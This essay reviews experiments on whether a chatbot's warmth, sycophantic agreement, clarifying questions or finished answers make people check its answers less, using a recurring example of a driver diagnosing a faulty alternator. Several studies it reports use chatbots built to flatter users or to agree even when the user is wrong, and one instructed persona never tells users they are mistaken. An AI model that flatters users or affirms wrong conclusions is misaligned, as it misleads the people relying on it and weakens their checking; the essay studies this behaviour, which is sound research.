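An assistant can be friendly without agreeing with anyone. Suppose the driver had asked what was wrong with her car without mentioning the alternator, and the assistant had praised her question and then suggested the alternator. The assistant would not have been agreeing with her, because she had not yet reached a conclusion. If she then skipped the garage's test because she liked the assistant, her mistake would come from affinity rather than from counting agreement as evidence. If an assistant is just as cheerful when it is wrong as when it is right, its cheerfulness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about what is wrong with the car.

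Liking the assistant could affect the driver at several points. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking) from verification and from reliance (whether the answer affects what a person decides). She could doubt the assistant and still not go to the garage, or go and still believe the assistant over the mechanic. All 18 studies the paper classifies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So if people accept more answers from a friendly assistant, that does not show that they checked fewer of them.

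### Recording which websites people open

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly measured whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, with the chatbot's answer already on the page. Each participant saw three correct answers and three wrong ones, assigned to the questions at random.

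Each participant used either a neutral chatbot or a warm one throughout. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers. The warm versions began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could send the chatbot a message, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the sites they visited, which is more reliable than asking people afterwards whether they checked.

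Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people visited non-AI websites (p = .50), consulted other AI sources (p = .75) or sent the chatbot a message (p = .39). Whether the chatbot was right made no difference to their website visits either. Most participants either visited at least one non-AI website for every one of the six questions (82 people) or never visited any (63). Only 54 visited them for some questions and not others.

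The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The estimated effect of warmth on visits to ordinary websites was −0.59 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.3 to 1.1. Warmth could therefore have done anything from cutting the odds of a visit by nine-tenths to tripling them. But participants differed far more than that, with a standard deviation of 5.33 on the same log-odds scale. Even the largest reduction in the interval would be less than half a standard deviation, too little to change the behaviour of someone who always checks or never does.

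The study also compared a friendly chatbot with a friendlier one. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warmth of the neutral chatbot at 4.78, above the midpoint, and the warm one at 5.66. The offer to explore the topic further could have encouraged some people to continue, offsetting any tendency of the friendly tone to make them stop. The set-up encouraged checking in both groups, since every page had a search button and everyone knew that the extension was recording their visits. Most people who opened the survey left when they learned they would have to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

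Participants who never checked were not necessarily stopping too early. They stood to gain 10 pence per question, which equals 29 seconds of pay at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour, and few people could settle one of these questions that fast.

### Whether warmth makes wrong answers more convincing

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance, although it did not change people's checking. When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people become uncertain when they find conflicting sources, and that a warm style then nudges them towards the chatbot without their noticing.

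| Chatbot's answers | Effect of warmth on agreement (log-odds) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.72 | 2.1 | .030 |
| Correct | 0.66 | 1.9 | .057 |
| All | 0.47 | 1.6 | .077 |

Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to 67%, which is a considerable effect. But these results don't show that the effect is specific to wrong answers. The estimates for wrong and correct answers differ by only 0.06, and each has a standard error of about a third of a point. One p-value is just under the conventional threshold of .05 and the other is just over it, but that is not evidence that the effects differ. The paper reports no test of the difference.

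A simpler reading is that a warm style makes people somewhat more willing to accept whatever the chatbot tells them. Even this is tentative, because the result for all the answers, which is based on twice the data, is not significant. If this reading is true, the harm depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. In this experiment it was wrong half the time, and warmth had no significant effect on overall accuracy. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten, accepting its answers more readily could make people more accurate on average, although they would also miss more of its mistakes.

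It is hard to test with these data whether warmth influenced participants without their noticing. When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of them held it against the chatbot. Few participants would be expected to mention warmth whether it had influenced them unnoticed or had no influence at all.

### Other experiments on tone

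A later experiment by the same three researchers does not support the simpler reading. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should set aside money for flood risks, as experts recommended. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It had no access to participants' decisions, so it could not have been adjusting its argument to agree with them. For some people it added greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it framed its explanations around their job, studies or hobbies.

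Warmth alone made the chatbot less persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than it did with the plain version. The personal framing alone had a similar effect, but a chatbot with both was about as persuasive as the plain version. Warmth had no detectable effect on decisions or trust. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it. There was no right answer to look up, so the experiment could not measure checking, but it found no sign that friendliness makes people more compliant.

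*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2024) found that a polite tone made people harder to mislead. 120 students answered 30 difficult quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on nine of them. Students chose the chatbot's wrong answer on 25% of questions when its tone was neutral and 20% when it was polite. The quiz scores make sense only if these are percentages of all 30 questions, so students accepted about five in six of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and two in three of the polite one's. They accepted correct answers from the two chatbots about equally often.

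Politeness is not quite the same as warmth, however. Pak and colleagues had a chatbot add phrases such as "with respect" to encyclopedia-style answers, and some of the results were awkward. The polite version of a false story about the architect of Hearst Castle ended with a statement that the matter deserved "polite further inquiry", which gave readers a reason to doubt the story. Students found the quiz more mentally demanding with the polite chatbot. They may have read its answers more closely, as Pak and colleagues suggest, or found them harder to read.

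Only one of these experiments on tone made people choose between accepting an answer and checking it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I*, had 50 people play a trivia game with two AI agents. On each question, the agent expressed some degree of confidence but did not reveal its answer. Players could rely on it, gaining points if it was right and losing them if it was wrong, or say that they would look up the answer later, for no points. One agent began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised players' ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% but increased reliance by less than 2%. Players' impressions of the agent's competence predicted their reliance better than their impressions of its warmth. Players did not have to look anything up, so the game measured what they intended to do more than what they would have done.

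A friendly style can create affinity, but it can also seem insincere. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, a paper from April 2026, warmth and competence both made people feel closer to an AI, and warmth had the larger estimated effect. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) found in an experiment with 224 people that people trusted an assistant less when it complimented them and changed its position to suit them, but more when it changed its position and kept a neutral tone.

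### Trust and habit

In the browser-tracking experiment, trust predicted checking far better than tone did. Participants whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about 15 times lower odds of visiting an ordinary website (−2.72 in log-odds). More trusting participants also consulted other AI sources less, but they were more likely to send the chatbot another message. The driver does much the same if she asks her assistant again whether the alternator is at fault, which doesn't verify the answer because she is consulting the same source.

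Yazan and colleagues measured this trust at the end, after the chatbot had given each person three wrong answers, but they treat it as something participants brought with them. People who looked things up were more likely to catch those mistakes, and may have trusted chatbots less as a result. The questionnaire asked about chatbots in general, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The figure of 15 therefore probably overstates how much trust discourages checking.

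The timing also affects the result for warmth. The analysis compared people with equal levels of trust, so if the warm chatbot made people more trusting and therefore less inclined to check, the estimate for warmth would not include that effect. Such an effect is less likely given that warmth did not change trust in the flood-risk experiment.

People can trust an assistant for a long time without good reason, because those who don't check its answers rarely discover its mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Participants adjusted to the quality of its advice only when the experimenters told them the correct answers. Without this feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The driver will get feedback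 from whether her battery goes flat again, but someone who asks about history or nutrition may never get any.

People may not know their own checking habits well. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided what to trust, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 participants used ordinary websites for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 used them either every time or never. Some of those 61 may still have varied their use of AI sources. Knowing more about chatbots did not make people significantly more likely to check, but it did help them answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong.

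Checking on ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm them. For example, the chatbot's wrong answer to a question about plant diversity was Venezuela, and a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, the correct answer. People who used other AI sources more were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend checking with such sources. But people were no more accurate on the questions where they used more AI sources than they usually did, which suggests that people who consult a second AI are more accurate for some other reason.

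### Answering questions before getting an answer

An assistant can make people feel understood by asking them questions. In 1991, Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described conversational grounding, the process by which people establish that they have understood one another well enough for their current purpose. If a driver tells a mechanic that a warning light comes on and he asks whether she means the one shaped like a battery, her answer and his nod establish which light she meant, but not what is wrong with the car. Still, because he clearly understood her description, she may feel less need to question his diagnosis.

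*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clarifying questions have this effect. The 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half received a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and the recommendation followed their answers.

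Each person received three recommendations, one that met every requirement in the instructions and two that each broke one requirement. In one faulty recommendation, the lock would take two weeks to arrive, although the instructions said it had to be installed within one week. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the mistake without consulting anything else. After 20 seconds, they could stop reviewing whenever they liked. They then either accepted the recommendation unchanged or wrote what they would ask the assistant to change.

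| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Opened a source | 46% | 37% |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Wrote a follow-up request | 54% | 40% |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

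All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for opening sources. People in the first group also spent longer reviewing correct recommendations (76 seconds against 53), so the time difference is not due to their writing about the mistakes they found. Answering questions seems to have convinced people that this task needed less checking, but general trust in the assistant did not differ between groups.

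People who had answered the assistant's questions were worse at finding mistakes in the parts of the recommendation they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. People who had answered no questions accepted 39%, so nearly all the extra acceptance of mistakes involved topics the assistant had asked about. Familiarity could explain the shorter review, because people who had already thought about installation, for example, could read that part faster. But if familiarity only made reading easier, they should also have been better at finding mistakes in that part.

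A more elaborate version of the familiarity explanation fits better. Someone who has said she wants to install the lock herself may look for that choice in the recommendation, find it and move on without checking the delivery date. This would be positive testing, since she looks only for what should be there if the assistant has done its job. Zheng and colleagues also accept that familiarity may direct people's attention this way.

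The difference in time may have another cause. The researchers did not count the time participants spent answering the questions as part of the review. Participants received a flat £3 and a small bonus, so those who had already spent time on the questions had a reason to hurry through the rest. They may also have done some of their thinking before the recommendation arrived.

People who answered questions also received recommendations that suited them better. The share of recommendations that people wanted to change because of a personal preference fell from 19% to 11%. That is a good reason to accept more recommendations, but not to accept a lock that arrives too late. A recommendation that reflects a person's choices may look more carefully prepared than it is. Zheng and colleagues think that both the better fit and the conversation itself contributed, but they say their data cannot separate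 the two effects. To do that, researchers would need an assistant that asks questions and ignores the answers, or one that knows people's preferences without asking.

The participants may also have been reasonable, since an assistant that asks sensible questions may well make fewer mistakes. If the driver's assistant asks whether the battery light comes on while she is driving, her answer is evidence about the alternator, and a diagnosis that takes it into account needs less checking. In the experiment, however, the questions were only about preferences, and both groups received the same number of faulty recommendations. Participants had no way of knowing this, but a real assistant could mislead people in the same way by asking what they want and then getting the facts wrong.

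At the end, the researchers explained each mistake and asked whether the participant had noticed it. In 84 cases, people said they had suspected a problem but had not identified it. They had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 90% of those cases, compared with 92% for people who had noticed nothing. Some may have remembered a suspicion only after hearing about the mistake. If the suspicions were real, though, doubt was usually not enough to make people look for the problem, even with the requirements in front of them.

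### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Agreement can also make people feel understood. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five studies, one lasting three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot supported users' views, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side. Both had the same tone instructions, so differences in their effects should come from affirmation rather than warmth.

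In the three-week study, 1,364 Americans either talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or had no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the others, and the feeling grew slightly during the study even though the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations.

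People were usually more inclined to seek advice from close friends and family than from their chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This could reduce checking, because friends and family are another source. If the driver has a brother who repairs cars, she could phone him to check the assistant's answer, but she may be less likely to if she thinks of the assistant as nearly his equal. The study did not measure whether people consulted their friends less, however, and those with the sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others as those with the neutral one.

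Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of this shift towards the chatbot, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and being in a better mood for 34%. These explanations overlap, and the researchers did not vary any of them separately, so the 59% is only a rough estimate. Increased certainty did not explain the shift. People with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues had compared endorsement only with criticism. If the same pattern holds for the disputes they studied, much of the difference they found in how right people felt came from criticism making people feel less right.

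A shorter study by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to measuring when people stop. They asked 592 people to describe a personal situation, name someone they would normally consult about it, and discuss it once with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked the situation through enough. The effect was small (0.26 standard deviations). A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would have the stronger feeling about 57% of the time when compared with a randomly chosen person from the neutral group. People often give this kind of feeling as their reason for ending a search, but the researchers did not track whether participants later consulted the person they had named.

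None of these experiments varied how much people liked an assistant and then recorded whether they checked its answers. A friendly tone has had no measured effect on checking and at most a tiny one on people's intention to check. The evidence that people scrutinize answers for less time when they feel an affinity with an assistant comes mainly from studies of clarifying questions, which made people feel better understood but also changed the recommendations they received. If a driver spends twenty minutes answering an assistant's questions about her car's symptoms, gets a compliment at the end, and then skips the garage's test, the questions are a more likely reason than the compliment.

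## Whether a finished answer ends the search by itself

The driver may have stopped because she had a complete, well-written answer to her question, rather than because the assistant agreed with her or was friendly. If so, she would have stopped just as soon after reading the same explanation in a repair manual, and a less agreeable or less friendly assistant would not have kept her looking any longer.

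A finished answer could have this effect without changing anyone's stopping rule. Suppose the driver always stops once she has an answer. With a search engine, she has to piece one together from several pages, and some of them will probably blame the drive belt or a faulty circuit. An assistant does this work for her, so she can be as careful as before and still stop without seeing the alternatives she would probably have come across by accident.

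This explanation fits best when the assistant supplies the answer. The driver already had her own theory, and a bare "yes" adds little to it. The explanation fits her case better if the assistant also developed her theory into a full account of what was wrong with the car.

### Chat compared with web search

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested a tool built on GPT-3.5 that handled each query separately, so it could not hold a conversation. They asked 90 Americans to play the owner of a delivery business and make five choices, each between two SUVs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used the AI tool, and others used a search engine that returned links.

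People using the AI tool averaged 1.6 minutes and 1.9 queries per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes and 2.5 queries for those using the search engine. Their queries were nearly twice as complex, so the lower count does not mean they asked for less information. Many people typed the whole comparison into the AI tool, while web searchers often looked up one car at a time. On the first four choices, both groups were right more than nine times in ten.

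The fifth choice involved a 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The AI model tended to give the car's cargo space with the seats up, although the task required the figure with them folded down. Of the people using web search, 93% chose correctly, compared with only 47% of those using the AI tool.

| Queries to the AI tool on the fifth choice | People | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 |
| Two | 10 | 6 |
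| Four or more | 11 | 11 |

Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about it again. The 11 people who made four or more queries received accurate answers throughout, probably because they asked for one measurement at a time. Their extra queries therefore don't show that they had caught the mistake.

A second experiment provides similar evidence. Nineteen people who saw the AI's answers as plain text asked it for the whole comparison on two choices in a row. All 19 were right on the first and wrong on the second, but only two asked a meaningful follow-up question on either.

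The tool had no friendly manner and no conclusion to agree with, so an impersonal answer seems to be enough to end many searches. It is unclear whether people stopped too soon, because they received a flat $4 even if they chose wrong. The web searchers also tended to stop when they found a finished answer. Many found pages that compared the two cars side by side, and most often they needed only two queries.

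A much larger study found no harm in stopping sooner. In *A New Era of Online Search*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) tracked a representative sample of 1,526 Americans as they did practical search tasks with ChatGPT or Google. NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, which appears to describe the same study, adds that participants were randomly assigned to a tool and could all visit other websites. ChatGPT users relied significantly less on web sources, but they finished faster and were more likely to find the correct solution. Participants still said they preferred Google, so liking ChatGPT is unlikely to explain why its users relied less on web sources.

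The outcome probably depends on how often the AI is right. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions and could look things up elsewhere. Those with access to an AI checked other sources less and answered less accurately than people without one.

Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, looked at verification more closely. They asked 22 people to think aloud while answering four yes-or-no health questions, using a screen with a search engine on one side and a chatbot on the other. The researchers coded four kinds of verification: considering where information came from, judging one source against another, looking for agreement between sources, and comparing a claim with what the participant already knew.

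Participants verified information on only one of the 17 occasions when they used just the chatbot, when one participant asked it for studies that supported its answer. They considered where information came from on 16 of the 26 occasions when they used just the search engine.

The study's design partly explains the contrast. The chatbot cited no sources, which practically ruled out the most common way of checking an answer. People also chose their own tools, and those who used only the chatbot had been more confident beforehand than those who used both (3.5 against 2.2 on a seven-point scale), so they had less reason to check. The chatbot-only answers were correct about as often (13 out of 17) as the search-only answers (20 out of 26).

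### Google's summaries in ordinary use

Many Google results pages now begin with an AI-written summary called an AI Overview. These summaries do not praise users or respond to their conclusions, so researchers can use them to study finished answers outside the laboratory. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that Google users are less likely to click on links when a summary appears. But Google does not show summaries at random, and a simple factual question may be both more likely to produce a summary and less likely to need a click.

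*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) used a field experiment to separate these explanations. For two weeks, 770 Americans used a browser extension that recorded their searches. For about half of them, chosen at random, it also removed every summary and moved the other results up. More than 95% of participants noticed no change or were unsure. The extension recorded when a summary would have appeared, so the researchers could compare similar searches with and without one.

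| Searches that led to no click on an ordinary result | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no summary | 50% | 47% |

The first row gives the true effect of summaries, which made people leave without clicking 18 percentage points more often. Without the experiment, we would have only the "summaries shown" column, which suggests an effect of 22 points. Most of that 22-point gap comes from the summaries, but the searches also differ somewhat. Even people who saw no summaries left without clicking 7 points more often when Google would have produced one.

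A person who leaves without clicking may have accepted the answer, given up, or typed a different query. However, people who saw summaries did not search more often than the others, so they don't seem to have made up for fewer clicks with more queries. Both groups considered information equally easy to find. The experiment did not record whether the people who clicked less ended up with worse answers.

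The summary's position also seems to matter. When it was at the top of the page, people made 0.32 clicks per search, compared with 0.60 when the extension hid it. A summary further down made no difference to clicks. Google chose the positions, so the questions may also have differed between them, but the pattern is consistent with a finished answer ending a search mainly when people see it before anything else.

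Records of people's browsing over longer periods are harder to interpret. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) found that people who started using AI tools in 2022 and 2023 eventually made over 20% fewer web searches than before. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, also followed people who adopted AI models, and report results that go against the concern that these models reduce engagement with the open web. These totals don't show when anyone stopped investigating a particular question. A person who moves half her questions from Google to an assistant may still investigate each one as thoroughly as before.

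### Explanations and cited sources

A finished answer often comes with its own support, such as an explanation or links to sources. People seem to make little use of the links, even though links should make checking easier. Google's summaries contain many links but still reduced clicks to outside websites. In the browser-tracking experiment on warmth, the chatbot's first answers all included working links, but participants who checked nearly always went elsewhere. Those links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened.

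Searching separately may be a better way to check an assistant's answer than opening the pages it cites. An assistant that has made a mistake will usually cite a page that seems to support it, so finding support there is weak evidence that the answer is correct. A separate search is more likely to turn up a page that disagrees. The greater danger is that people see links and don't check at all. *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* (Huang and Hong, 2025) cites earlier research in which references made AI systems seem significantly more reliable.

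Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing. According to Yazan and colleagues, a 2024 study by Si and colleagues found that people judged claims less accurately when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. But overall, people using ChatGPT checked claims faster than people reading Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately. An explanation may also leave out the part that needs checking. Spatharioti and colleagues instructed their tool to show its working, but readers can't tell from correct arithmetic that the cargo figure is for the wrong seat position.

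People keep asking when an answer disappoints them. In *Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025), 450 people discussed decisions with ChatGPT, and those whose expectations it fell short of wrote more detailed prompts. A wrong answer that looks complete doesn't give people this cue to continue.

### Whether a later stop is a better one

Stopping a search early does harm only if searching further would have helped. Mayerhofer and colleagues asked participants for an answer and a confidence rating before and after they searched. They took the correct answers from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

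| Question (correct answer) | Correct before → after | Confidence before → after (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Do sealants prevent tooth decay? (yes) | 77% → 100% | 3.8 → 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? (yes) | 55% → 95% | 2.8 → 5.4 |
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? (no) | 64% → 36% | 1.4 → 5.0 |
| Does traction help lower back pain? (no) | 59% → 14% | 2.1 → 5.5 |

Searching raised confidence on every question, but it improved accuracy on only two and reduced it on the others. Overall, participants gave 56 correct answers out of 88 before searching and 54 afterwards.

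After searching, participants concluded that a treatment worked 43 times out of 44 when it did, and 33 times out of 44 when it did not. A "yes" therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, which makes it little better evidence than a sycophantic assistant's agreement. Much of what participants read seems to have favoured the treatment whether or not it worked, and reading more of the same would not have corrected them.

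Verification did not appear to help either. Across the 88 searches, the correlation between using at least one kind of verification and giving a correct answer was close to zero (0.03). But people used both tools more often on the two hardest questions, and they verified more when they used both. If people check most on hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong, checking can look useless even when it helps. The sample was also small. Even if all 88 searches were independent, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.24. The most common kind of verification was just looking at where a page came from.

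Huang and Hong controlled for difficulty by having the same 15 people judge the same answers twice. ChatGPT had answered 30 yes-or-no questions about Alzheimer's disease, 28 of them correctly. The participants first judged its answers from their own knowledge, then judged them again with ten Google results beside each one.

The search results raised the time per question from 39 to 82 seconds. Participants accepted more of the 28 correct answers (21.7 on average, up from 19.6), but also more of the two wrong ones (1.5, up from 1.0), though the increase for wrong answers narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, so some of these shifts may come from people who went from unsure to convinced. Over the 30 questions, participants spent nearly 22 extra minutes to make 1.6 more correct judgments on average.

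People who clicked more links were better at rejecting wrong answers (a correlation of 0.63), which suggests that thorough checking helps more than glancing at the results. This evidence is weak because there were only two wrong answers to reject, and careful people may both click more and judge better.

Searching can even strengthen false beliefs. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on false news. According to Yazan and colleagues, searching made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. People with lower digital literacy were especially prone to finding unreliable results.

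In the 2021 experiment on misinformation, searching weakened false beliefs instead. The results may differ because a search about a recent false story can lead mostly to pages that repeat it. The driver would have the same problem if everyone on the forums blamed the alternator for dim headlights.

### When stopping early makes sense

It can therefore be reasonable to accept a good answer quickly when the available checks are slow or unreliable. Participants in Huang and Hong's study got about 22 of the 30 judgments right with Google's help. Someone who had accepted every ChatGPT answer without checking would have got 28. The participants could not have known that ChatGPT was so accurate on these questions, but people who use an assistant every day may have some idea of how often it is right.

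However, counting correct judgments treats every mistake as equally serious. One of the two wrong answers was that people have, in rare cases, recovered from Alzheimer's disease. Believing this could harm a family deciding on a relative's care far more than doubting several correct answers would.

The driver's decision depends on which check she is considering. At 90% confidence, the garage's test is worth $40 to her, because it would certainly reveal a wrong diagnosis. Suppose an evening of reading forums would reveal a wrong diagnosis only a quarter of the time, which is how often the health searchers reached the right answer about treatments that don't work. The reading would then be worth at most $10, and she would do better to skip it and pay $20 for the test. If she were only advised to check more, she could easily choose the forums instead.

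Speed also has a drawback that accuracy scores can miss. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 people, supports the theory that people learn a topic less deeply from an AI's synthesis than from web search, even when the core facts are the same. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which part to order, but it matters more to someone who will have to recognise a mistake later, because much of what she would need to spot it is in the pages she didn't read.

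The case for stopping early has probably grown stronger since these comparisons with web search, several of which used GPT-3.5. Yazan and colleagues tried to reuse questions that earlier models had answered badly, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write harder ones. As assistants improve, a typical answer needs less checking. But the new questions were difficult because online sources conflict or only nearly fit the question, which can mislead people as well as assistants. If most of the remaining errors are of this kind, people will have less reason to check, and their checks will be less likely to catch an error.

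## Do people stop sooner when the assistant agrees with their conclusion?

People can stop investigating once they have an answer, even if nobody has agreed with it, so a fair test of agreement has to compare people who hold the same answer on the same evidence. Suppose two drivers have each made the same two checks and typed "so it's the alternator, right?" One assistant replies "yes" and the other "that's one possibility". If agreement makes people stop sooner, the driver who read "yes" should be more likely to order the part next.

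### The claim as a difference in probability

Let *E* be the evidence a person has when she states her conclusion. Let *s*(yes, *E*) be the probability that she accepts her answer at the next step, given that she was still investigating and the assistant affirmed it. Let *s*(neutral, *E*) be the same probability after a neutral reply. The claim is that

Δ = *s*(yes, *E*) − *s*(neutral, *E*) > 0.

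If 45 of 100 drivers order the part after a "yes", and 30 of 100 do so after a neutral reply, the difference, Δ, is 15 percentage points. The comparison leaves out drivers who had made up their minds before they asked, because they would stop whatever the reply, and including them would make Δ look smaller than it is. It also distinguishes accepting an answer from giving up.

Δ can be zero even if agreement makes everyone more confident, since a rise in confidence ends a search only when it takes a person past her threshold. Agreement could also end a search by lowering the threshold. A driver might remain at 9 to 1 but decide that this is good enough now that someone has backed her up. A study that measured only confidence would miss this effect.

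Another difficulty arises after the first reply. Suppose each group of 200 drivers contains 100 hasty people and 100 careful ones. After a neutral reply, 60% of the hasty drivers and 10% of the careful ones stop investigating. A "yes" raises these figures to 90% and 15%. The same percentages apply at the next step.

| | Neutral reply | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating before the first reply | 200 | 200 |
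| Stop after it | 70 (35%) | 105 (53%) |
| Investigating before the second reply | 130 | 95 |
| Stop after it | 33 (25%) | 22 (23%) |

Agreement makes each person more inclined to stop, but by the second reply the group the assistant agreed with seems slightly less inclined to stop than the other group, because most of its hasty members have already left. A study should therefore compare people at the first reply after they state a conclusion, or compare the total number of checks they make.

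### Four versions of one assistant

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how long people kept talking to assistants that differed in how readily they agreed. They used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, with four personas. The objective persona was to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic persona was to affirm first and raise any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona was to agree even if it had doubts, and never to tell users they were wrong. The baseline persona had no special instructions.

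The personas behaved as intended. When a simulated user repeatedly defended a wrong answer, the objective persona finished with the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline, 45% for the soft-sycophantic persona and 9% for the hard-sycophantic one. On ordinary knowledge questions, with no user pushing an answer, all four scored between 53% and 54%.

In the first of two experiments, 200 Americans each discussed three policy proposals, such as making a four-day working week standard, with one persona. They rated their opinion and confidence before and after each discussion. In the second, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with one persona's feedback.

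| | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per discussion | 3.57 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.28 |
| Discussions after which opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions after which confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Words added to each email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Gain in email score (0–5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

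People had slightly more exchanges with the objective persona than with the hard-sycophantic one, as we would expect if agreement makes people stop sooner, but differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = .708). If people were equally likely to stop after every exchange, the averages would imply a 28% chance of stopping each time with the objective persona and about 30% with the hard-sycophantic one.

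These results don't rule out an effect of agreement on when people stop, because participants had little say in when to stop. The instructions required at least four exchanges and suggested finishing within six or seven, and the software allowed no more than seven. A fault in the interface let some people finish before the fourth exchange. Discussions averaged 3.41 exchanges, below the required four, so many participants probably left about as soon as they could. All participants received the same payment however long they talked.

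The rules also prevented some normal ways of finishing or continuing. The software rejected messages like "I agree" unless they came with a reason, so a satisfied participant who was short of four exchanges had to think of something else to contribute. Participants were not allowed to use search engines or other AI tools, so they could not verify anything within the rules. The proposals were matters of opinion, so a longer discussion could not have led participants to a correct answer.

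Participants also didn't all have the same evidence. People who talked to the objective persona moved 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposals, on a five-point scale, than people who talked to the baseline persona. They had probably heard more arguments against the proposals. New arguments give a person something to answer, which could prolong a discussion even if the absence of agreement had no effect.

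Discussion raised confidence by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the increase did not differ significantly between personas. But people were much more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective persona than after talking to the baseline one. Losses were also nearly three times as common with the hard-sycophantic persona, which agreed the most, as with the baseline. This suggests that agreement does not simply protect confidence.

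Chance may be part of the explanation. If each persona took part in about 150 of the 597 discussions, the percentages correspond to roughly 21, 5, 10 and 14 discussions in which someone lost confidence. The overall difference between personas was also not quite statistically significant after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested (p = .056). Some people may also become suspicious when an assistant agrees with everything.

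### More revision without better emails

The email experiment gave people a little more freedom, letting them submit whenever they liked after getting feedback at least twice. They averaged 3.06 exchanges per email, about one more than required, and this number did not differ significantly between personas (p = .985).

People who had the objective persona added about eight more words per email than people who had the soft-sycophantic persona, a statistically reliable difference. A broader measure of how much they changed the text showed no reliable difference between personas. People could easily add words because the assistant pointed out a missing detail, without becoming more critical of their own drafts.

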